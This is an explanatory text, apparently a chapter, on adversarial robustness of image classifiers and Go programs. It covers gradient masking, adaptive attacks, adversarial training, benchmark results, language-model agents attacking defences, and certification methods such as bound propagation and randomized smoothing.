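*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness, without a proof, against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

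Some of the seven contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding or image compression. Against these, the attack runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others made random choices for each input, so a gradient computed for one set of choices was misleading for the next. Against these, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Two defences ran a long optimisation on each image, which can make gradients vanish or explode, so the attack avoids differentiating through the optimisation.

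| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in its designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a string of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches, among other methods | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

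The defences used different datasets and limits, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and it succeeded even when they counted only images that the network misclassified ten times out of ten.

PixelDefend assumes that adversarial examples lie where $P$ assigns low probability. Defense-GAN applied the same idea to handwritten digits, replacing each image with the closest one that an image generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, so a defence that always found the closest image would leave them unchanged. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time against the actual defence, which only approximates this search.

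Adding gradient masking to a sound defence can weaken it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reportedly had 80% accuracy under attack. A new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined network had trained against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

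- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradient succeed more often than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes find failures that a gradient search misses.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

In each case, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one, so it must be missing inputs that make the model fail. Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against their gradient attack but only 67% against adversarial images computed on another network.

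The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence does. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had warned it might.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

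An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Almost no one tested new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline network. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

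Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, and they call the problem "methodological rather than technical". Designers had often tested a new defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. They also used attacks that were more complicated than necessary, which made it hard to tell why an attack failed.

Some tests used an attack that could not have worked even with a perfect search, because it maximised the wrong quantity. Suppose an attacker has to raise two scores above zero, one to fool the classifier and one to get past a detector, and the attack maximises their sum. An input with scores of 10 and $-1$ has a higher sum than one with scores of 2 and 2, but only the second fools both. The search would settle on the first, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the defence had held. Tramèr and colleagues found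 this kind of mismatch in many evaluations.

Attacks with a simpler goal got past several detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and alters the input image until the network's internal representation of it matches that of the chosen image. A detector that inspects this representation then finds nothing unusual.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs survive, so the prediction changes erratically and the gradient is useless. The measured accuracy of such a defence depends heavily on the attack. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, a network with this defence has 18.5% accuracy under a standard set of attacks and 7.4% under a longer search that includes an attack without gradients.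 Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

### The defence that lasted

Madry and others (2017) began from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ the label of $x$, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. The trainer chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over $P$.

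No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and others approximate it with a search. It starts at a random point in the perturbation set and takes several steps to raise the loss. After each step, it pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. Distorting the gradient at one point has little effect on such a search, which makes it harder for a network to satisfy the objective by masking. Madry and others also restarted the search from a very large number of random points, and the losses it reached were all similar. This suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs with a much higher loss.

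The search may miss the worst input, so it gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. A certificate requires an upper bound, so adversarial training doesn't prove that the finished network is robust. But the defence has held up against later attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims, and they listed its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47% when an attacker may change each pixel by about 8/255. RobustBench now gives the original network 44.04%, compared with 0% for a standard network, so years of better attacks have lowered the defence's measured accuracy by only about three percentage points.

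One-step training can also work if the step starts from a random point in the perturbation set. "Fast is better than free", a 2020 paper that uses this method, scores 43.21%, almost the same as the original. So training on attacked images was a sound idea, and the weakness of the 2014 version was in how it searched for them.

### Changes that the training did not cover

The maximum in the formula is taken over one perturbation set, and the resulting robustness mostly does not extend beyond it. Engstrom and others (2017) tried rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of a few pixels, and kept the worst combination for each picture. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one to below 10%. The attack needed no gradients because there were few enough combinations to try them all. A slight rotation preserves a picture's content but changes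 many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the training had not covered it.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that training against several kinds of change at once cannot always solve this problem. They used a model like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose an attacker may either change every feature by 0.06, which reverses the weak features, or change a single feature by 2, which can reverse the strong one. A positive input with its weak features reversed looks exactly like a negative input with its strong feature reversed. In both, the strong feature is usually $+1$ and the weak ones lean negative. Any classifier has to give both the same answer, so an attacker who can choose between the two methods makes it fail at least half the time.

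In this model, a classifier could withstand either attack alone by relying on the strong feature or on the weak ones. The conflict may be less sharp in real images, but Tramèr and Boneh found trade-offs there too. When they trained a network on handwritten digits against three kinds of perturbation limit at once, its accuracy under attack was only about 50%, partly because the training itself led to gradient masking.

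Kang and others (2019) measured how far robustness transfers between types of attack, using 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Robustness to one type did not always bring robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it. In a follow-up, they added attacks that a defender was unlikely to anticipate, such as simulated fog and snow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the failure of robustness to transfer between threat models among the main limitations of adversarial training.

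### Go, where every legal position counts

The board game Go has no perturbation set. An opponent may steer the game into any legal position, and the result of the game shows whether an attack worked, so nobody has to argue about labels or how visible a change is. Go also looks like an easy place to achieve robustness, because the best programs play far better than people, an opponent can make only a limited number of moves, and programs train against an opponent from the start.

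Wang and others (2022) defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training an adversary against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters or gradients. It won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo fails to recognise that the group is in danger until the adversary captures it. People can learn to carry out the attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it.

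Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

- **Hand-written positions.** KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, starting in December 2022. Well under 1% of its training games began from such positions.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
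- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that this kept it from judging large rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column gives the number of positions that the program examined before each move.

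| Defended program | New adversary | Adversary's win rate | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-written positions, December 2023 | A variant of the ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same program | A "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo with more hand-written positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
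| The same program | A separately trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |
| The transformer program | A variant of the ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did work against the attacks they had trained on. KataGo trained with hand-written positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program trained over nine rounds could usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But new attacks took little computation to develop. The separately trained adversary required less than 5% of the computation used for the program it defeated, and the gift attack required 6%. Nearly all of the new attacks were variants of the same ring. People see only slight differences between these variants and find them no harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

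More search helped in some cases. When the program from the nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But the last round's adversary still won 42% of games when the program examined sixteen times as many positions.

The transformer program had the same weakness, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Nothing in those games pushes an opponent with the same blind spot to explore it. They also note that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might still succeed. In the repeated rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so building such a collection would require less computationally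 intensive ways to produce attacks.

### Where image robustness stands

In April 2026, the best network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, which dates from 2024, classified 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.71% under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The best accuracy under attack was already about 66% in late 2020, so most of the improvement on the original 44% came in the first few years. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the top network in RobustBench's ranking classified 75.22% of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack.

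Masking still affects the top of the ranking. A 2024 method called MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the leading network. It scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, which would have put it in first place, but only 73.10% under an attack that approximates the gradient through the extra step. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks computed on the network it was built from.

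The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

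where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Some of the constants depend on how realistic the images are. Growth in $N$ and $D$ shrinks the first two terms, but $E$ remains. For perfectly realistic images, the fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network required. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on better training methods and network designs.

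They also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimate from the answers that people would classify about 90% of all attacked pictures correctly. Roughly 10%, including one picture of a horse, no longer look like their original label. Such a picture counts as an error for the network even when its answer matches what people now see, so the gap between networks and people is smaller than the difference between 74% and 100%.

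Both estimates are rough. The human study was small, and its pictures came from a search against a network, so they do not show how well people would do against a search aimed at them. The figure of $10^{30}$ comes from extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude from one family of training methods, and a better method would change the constants.

### Can a program do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues believe that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. This makes evaluation slow and dependent on the evaluator's skill. RobustBench avoids the problem by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation on its inputs, which excludes the three sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. The organisers argue that a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack is accurate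 enough for the remaining networks, although they also accept results from stronger attacks.

An automated search for attacks can find more adversarial examples than a fixed set of attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) split known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the combination that worked best on each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

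*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can break defences on their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions from a course on breaking defences. An agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the permitted limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half.

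In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. In an earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of 51 defences running in the required form, obtained a usable gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Old code was a large part of the difficulty, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one programming library. Masking was another obstacle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a fix when the gradient pointed in a useless direction.

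These results come from models released by mid-2025, so we can infer little from them about what current agents could do. They are also a better measure of the agents than of the defences, because a defence that an agent fails to break may still be weak. Even so, the low cost is promising for evaluation. In the earlier version, an attempt on one defence cost about $0.50 to $4, so designers could run many such attacks before publishing.

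### Bad tests or an impossible task?

The researchers who broke the defences conclude only that the designers tested them badly, not that nobody can build a robust classifier. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques may have merit, but that nobody has yet shown it with a strong enough test. They also chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ways of failing, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not indicate how often defences fail in general. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs, and they could not refute the claims of the two defences that used adversarial training.

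Much supports this reading. Gradient masking is a specific mistake with a known remedy, and the failure of a masked defence is not evidence about defences that do not mask. Adversarial training avoids the mistake and has raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from zero to nearly 75%. None of the theorems about photographs rules out further progress.

Better tests don't produce better defences, though. Weak testing cannot explain the results in Go, where Tseng and colleagues tested their own three defences with freshly trained adversaries, as the critics of image defences recommend, and all three still failed. After a decade of work, the best network on CIFAR-10 is wrong on more than a quarter of attacked pictures, and less than half of these errors occur because the attack changed the picture's correct label. This history is good reason to doubt any new defence tested only with its designers'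 own attacks, and some reason to think that the problem is hard, but it cannot show that the problem has no solution.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas confirming the claim would require showing that every possible attack fails. The robust accuracy RobustBench reports for a network is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower.

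## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input alters the model's output. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better attack may still succeed. For the earlier linear classifier, one line of arithmetic was enough for a proof. There are two main ways to certify a deep network. One is to bound the network's output over the whole set of allowed changes. The other is to take a vote over many noisy copies of the input and derive a guarantee from how one-sided the vote is.

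### Following a set of inputs through a network

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$

and outputs class A if the score $s = h_1 - h_2 - 1$ is positive. For the input $(3, 2)$, $h_1 = 5$, $h_2 = 1$ and $s = 3$, so the output is A. We want to know whether it stays A if an attacker changes each input by up to 1.

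The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for each quantity in turn. Since $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 3, $h_1$ lies between 3 and 7 and $h_2$ between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least $3 - 3 - 1 = -1$, which does not rule out a negative score. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest $h_1$, at $(2, 1)$, with the highest $h_2$, at $(4, 1)$, and no single input produces both.

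A better method bounds each neuron by a linear formula in the inputs. Here $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The other neuron has a bend at zero, but the straight line $0.75(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ is never below it for these inputs. Substituting both gives

$$s \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.75(x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 1 \;=\; 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 1.75.$$

The right side is smallest at $(2, 1)$, where it is 0.5. The score is therefore always positive, which is a certificate.

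To find the exact minimum, a verifier can split the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $s = 2x_2 - 1$, which is at least 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $s = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is at least 2. In this method, called branch and bound, each neuron that could be on either side of its bend may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could mean $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, cases. In practice, a verifier splits a case further only if the linear bounds don't settle it.

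A method that stops at the linear bounds is conservative and may fail to certify a robust input. An exact method always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

### How large a network can be

Research groups have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results varied widely between types of network:

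| Networks | Parameters | Instances solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft, with five inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a convolutional network for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 values. When only a few inputs vary, most neurons stay on one side of the bend in their activation function, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into separate cases. The transformer instances allow changes of only 1/255 per value, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The transformer benchmark also excludes the pictures that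 a simple method could verify, so the 123 proofs are all for harder cases.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Developers can also design a network so that its output changes only slowly as its input changes. If a two-class network's score $f(x)$ changes by at most $K$ (a Lipschitz bound) per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least $|f(x)|/K$ to change the score's sign. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $K = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$, even if no change to the input is doubled by every layer.

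*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. The network's other operations do not increase distances either, so $K = 1$ for the whole network. One ordinary run then gives the certified radius. Earlier networks of this kind were mostly small, but Hu and colleagues trained theirs with up to two billion parameters, and accuracy on ImageNet kept improving with size.

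### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ without analysing the network's layers. For an input $x$, $g$ outputs the class that $f$ outputs most often when random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every coordinate of $x$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this construction in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

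Suppose $f$ outputs class A on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and an attacker shifts $x$ by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers with this share, the one that loses the most votes for A is a half-space, whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. The same shape was the worst case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For this classifier, A's share after the shift is

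$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, so $g$ still outputs A for every shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

No larger radius is possible without further information about $f$, because the half-space has the same $p$ and changes its output just beyond $R$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

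1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate occurs.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true share, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

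The second step uses fresh copies because a class may have won the first count by luck, and reusing the same copies would then bias the estimate.

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a picture with 150,528 values, the noise has a typical length of 194, so the radius is 0.6% of that length. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all the values, each one moves by 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. A change concentrated in fewer values can be much more visible. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

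Sampling also limits the radius because, as with a clean test record, a finite number of samples can't show that the error rate is zero. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, so $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$. A million copies would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$, and doubling the original limit to $7.6\sigma$ would take roughly 500 trillion.

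In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds because 100 copies were enough, but the system then abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent by forcing them even on certified inputs. The theorem guarantees that class A keeps its majority inside the radius, but that majority can shrink to barely more than half, and a small sample is then not enough to determine which class is ahead.

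A larger noise level $\sigma$ allows larger radii but also hides more of the picture, and the best $\sigma$ differs between pictures. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each picture is risky, because the proof compares $x$ with its neighbours under the same noise, and an attacker's change could also alter the chosen $\sigma$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is one attempt to use noise that depends on the input.

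### How much accuracy researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. The base network in randomised smoothing has to recognise very noisy pictures, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. In "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!", Carlini, Tramèr and others (2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The result from Carlini and colleagues appears below with some other leading ones, along with Cohen and colleagues' figures for larger radii.

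| Dataset | Allowed change | Source and year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value ($\ell_\infty$) | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value ($\ell_\infty$) | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 36/255 ($\ell_2$) | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 108/255 ($\ell_2$) | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
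| ImageNet | total length 36/255 ($\ell_2$) | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | total length 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | Carlini, Tramèr and others, 2022 | 83% | 71% |
| ImageNet | total length 1.0 ($\ell_2$) | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | total length 1.0 ($\ell_2$) | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | total length 3.0 ($\ell_2$) | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 44% | 12% |

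The choice of norm greatly affects how much an attacker can change a picture. A limit of 36/255 on the total length of the change lets an attacker shift one value by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.65 of a level each. A limit of 8/255 per value lets an attacker shift every value by 8 levels, for a total length of 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255. At the per-value limit, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.5%, while the leading network on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy under attack.

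Slow verification explains little of this gap, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures for the network that scored 35.5%. The network itself is less accurate, even on unaltered pictures, because its training favoured outputs that are easy to bound. Verification time matters more at 2/255, where a wider version of the network classified 85.4% of pictures correctly. The verifier certified 60.3% of pictures and left 14.3% undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

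On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more pictures than the Lipschitz approach at a radius of 1.0, even though the smoothing figures are seven years older. But smoothing has to run the model thousands of times per picture, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

Some reported figures also depend on approximations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values sum to at most 3.0 (the $\ell_1$ norm), compared with 29.2% for an earlier method that samples uniform noise. Instead of sampling, the new method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. This proves something about the actual network only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

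### A constant output can be wrong

The proofs in this section show that a network's output stays the same for all inputs near a given one. Certified accuracy also measures whether that output is correct, by checking it against test labels. New inputs in use have no labels, so a certificate guarantees only that an input's neighbours get the same answer. Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered pictures, and its certificates could cover some of those wrong answers.

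A certificate can prove more when people can write down the correct behaviour as a formula, which nobody has done for recognising a dog in a picture. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, small networks certify the safety of a control system, such as a robot, whose state is described by two to six numbers. The verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds for every state in a bounded region. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, six with a proof and six with a counterexample. Each proof is a worst-case guarantee over the whole region and requires no labelled examples, but whether it holds for the real system depends on how accurately the equations describe that system.

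Certified accuracy is also an average over inputs from $P$, like robust error, so it may be quite different on data from another source.

### Changes that the proof does not cover

A certificate covers only the input changes in its perturbation set. None of the certificates in the table would normally cover an image shifted by one pixel. Adversarial training has the same limitation, but people may trust a proof too much if they forget which changes it covers.

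Researchers can define other perturbation sets. One benchmark in the competition models how an indoor scene looks when a camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a generative network to model how handwritten digits look when they slant. The verifier proved 64 of its 72 properties and refuted the other eight. These proofs cover the slanted digits that the generator can produce, so they apply to real handwriting only if the generator imitates it well.

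### Smoothing when every pixel may change

Randomised smoothing certifies a prediction against changes up to a given Euclidean length, but many researchers want a guarantee against changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in each value. Changing all $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ gives a total length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is 12.2 for an ImageNet picture and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. With 100,000 samples, smoothing can certify a length of at most $3.8\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a length of 12.2 would therefore require a $\sigma$ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

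*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a line of negative results about smoothing. Three papers from 2020 showed in particular that certifying robustness to per-value changes through smoothing gets harder as the number of input values, $n$, grows. Blum and others proved that, for any kind of noise, protecting every possible base classifier against changes of $\varepsilon$ per value requires a standard deviation that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for nearly all of the values. Kumar and others showed that, with independent noise of a fixed size, the largest change per value that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Yang and others found a similar limit for any method that uses only the probabilities of the classes under noise.

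Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, which makes these results less discouraging. Averaging an ImageNet picture over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels gives a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 7, so noise of 3.2 falls to about 0.46, while a change of 8/255 per value stays at most 8/255. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about $\ell_2$ radii, which can grow with resolution because $\sigma$ can. Extra pixels therefore do not by themselves make the task harder, just as enlarging handwritten digits did not make them more vulnerable.

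ImageNet's extra pixels do not help either. A classifier would have to give up most of the fine detail, and at a noise level of 0.46 it would reach the required radius only if it assigned all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class. The theorems apply only to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box. A method that used more information about the network could certify more, but it would lose the main advantage of smoothing, which is that smoothing works for any network.

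### Large certificates for wrong answers

A classifier can give a wrong answer with a certificate on an altered input, so a certificate does not show that an input is trustworthy. Using it as such a check assumes that altered inputs lie close to the boundary between classes and therefore get small radii. "Breaking certified defenses" (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents an attack that avoids this by making smooth changes to the colour and shading of a whole picture. The changes are large in the certified norm but hard for people to notice, and they move the picture deep into the wrong class, so the classifier certifies a wrong answer. The attack succeeded against both smoothed classifiers and networks with certificates from bound propagation.

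Brightening every value of an ImageNet picture by 10 grey levels is a change of length 15.2, far beyond any radius in the table, although the picture would look almost the same to most people. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered picture, so a stronger attack gives a larger certified radius for the wrong class.

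None of this contradicts the theorem. If the original picture has a certified radius of $R_1$ and the altered one has a radius of $R_2$ for a different class, no picture can lie within both radii, since the classifier would have to give it two different outputs. The two pictures must therefore be at least $R_1 + R_2$ apart. An attacker has to make a change at least this long, but the change can still be inconspicuous.

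### When the answer ought to change

A certificate can also cover changes that should alter the output. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. If a classifier had certificates of this size for all of its correct answers, those answers would all have to be the same class, because the classifier gives the grey picture only one class.

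Smaller radii can cause the same problem for particular pictures. In "Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations", Tramèr, Behrmann and others (2020) altered handwritten digits within classifiers' certified limits. People read some of the results as different digits, but the classifiers kept their original answers, as the proofs guaranteed. These are adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but they count as successes in certified accuracy, which compares every output with the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and others also found that training for robustness to small changes made classifiers more prone to keeping their answer when the correct digit had changed.

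Choosing a smaller radius avoids some of these errors, but a single distance cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. On a greyscale medical scan of 224 by 224 pixels, a tumour might show as a bright spot of 2 by 2 pixels. Changing those four pixels from black to white is a change of length 2, while brightening the whole scan by 10 grey levels is a change of length 8.8. A radius large enough to cover the harmless brightening also covers the appearance of the tumour, so a classifier certified at that radius on the tumour-free scan would have to give the same answer when the tumour is present.

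### What no later attack can undo

A valid certificate covers every change in the stated perturbation set, including those that no known attack would find. Certified accuracy therefore cannot fall when better attacks appear, whereas accuracy measured under attack can. For the network with 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, the verifier left 6.6% of pictures undecided, so the network's robust accuracy on the test set lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. Further work can narrow this range, but no attack within the perturbation set can push the accuracy below 66.0%.

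A robustness certificate can be invalid. A smoothing certificate with 99.9% confidence may be wrong up to one time in a thousand, so 10,000 of them could include about ten false ones. Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 verifier competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

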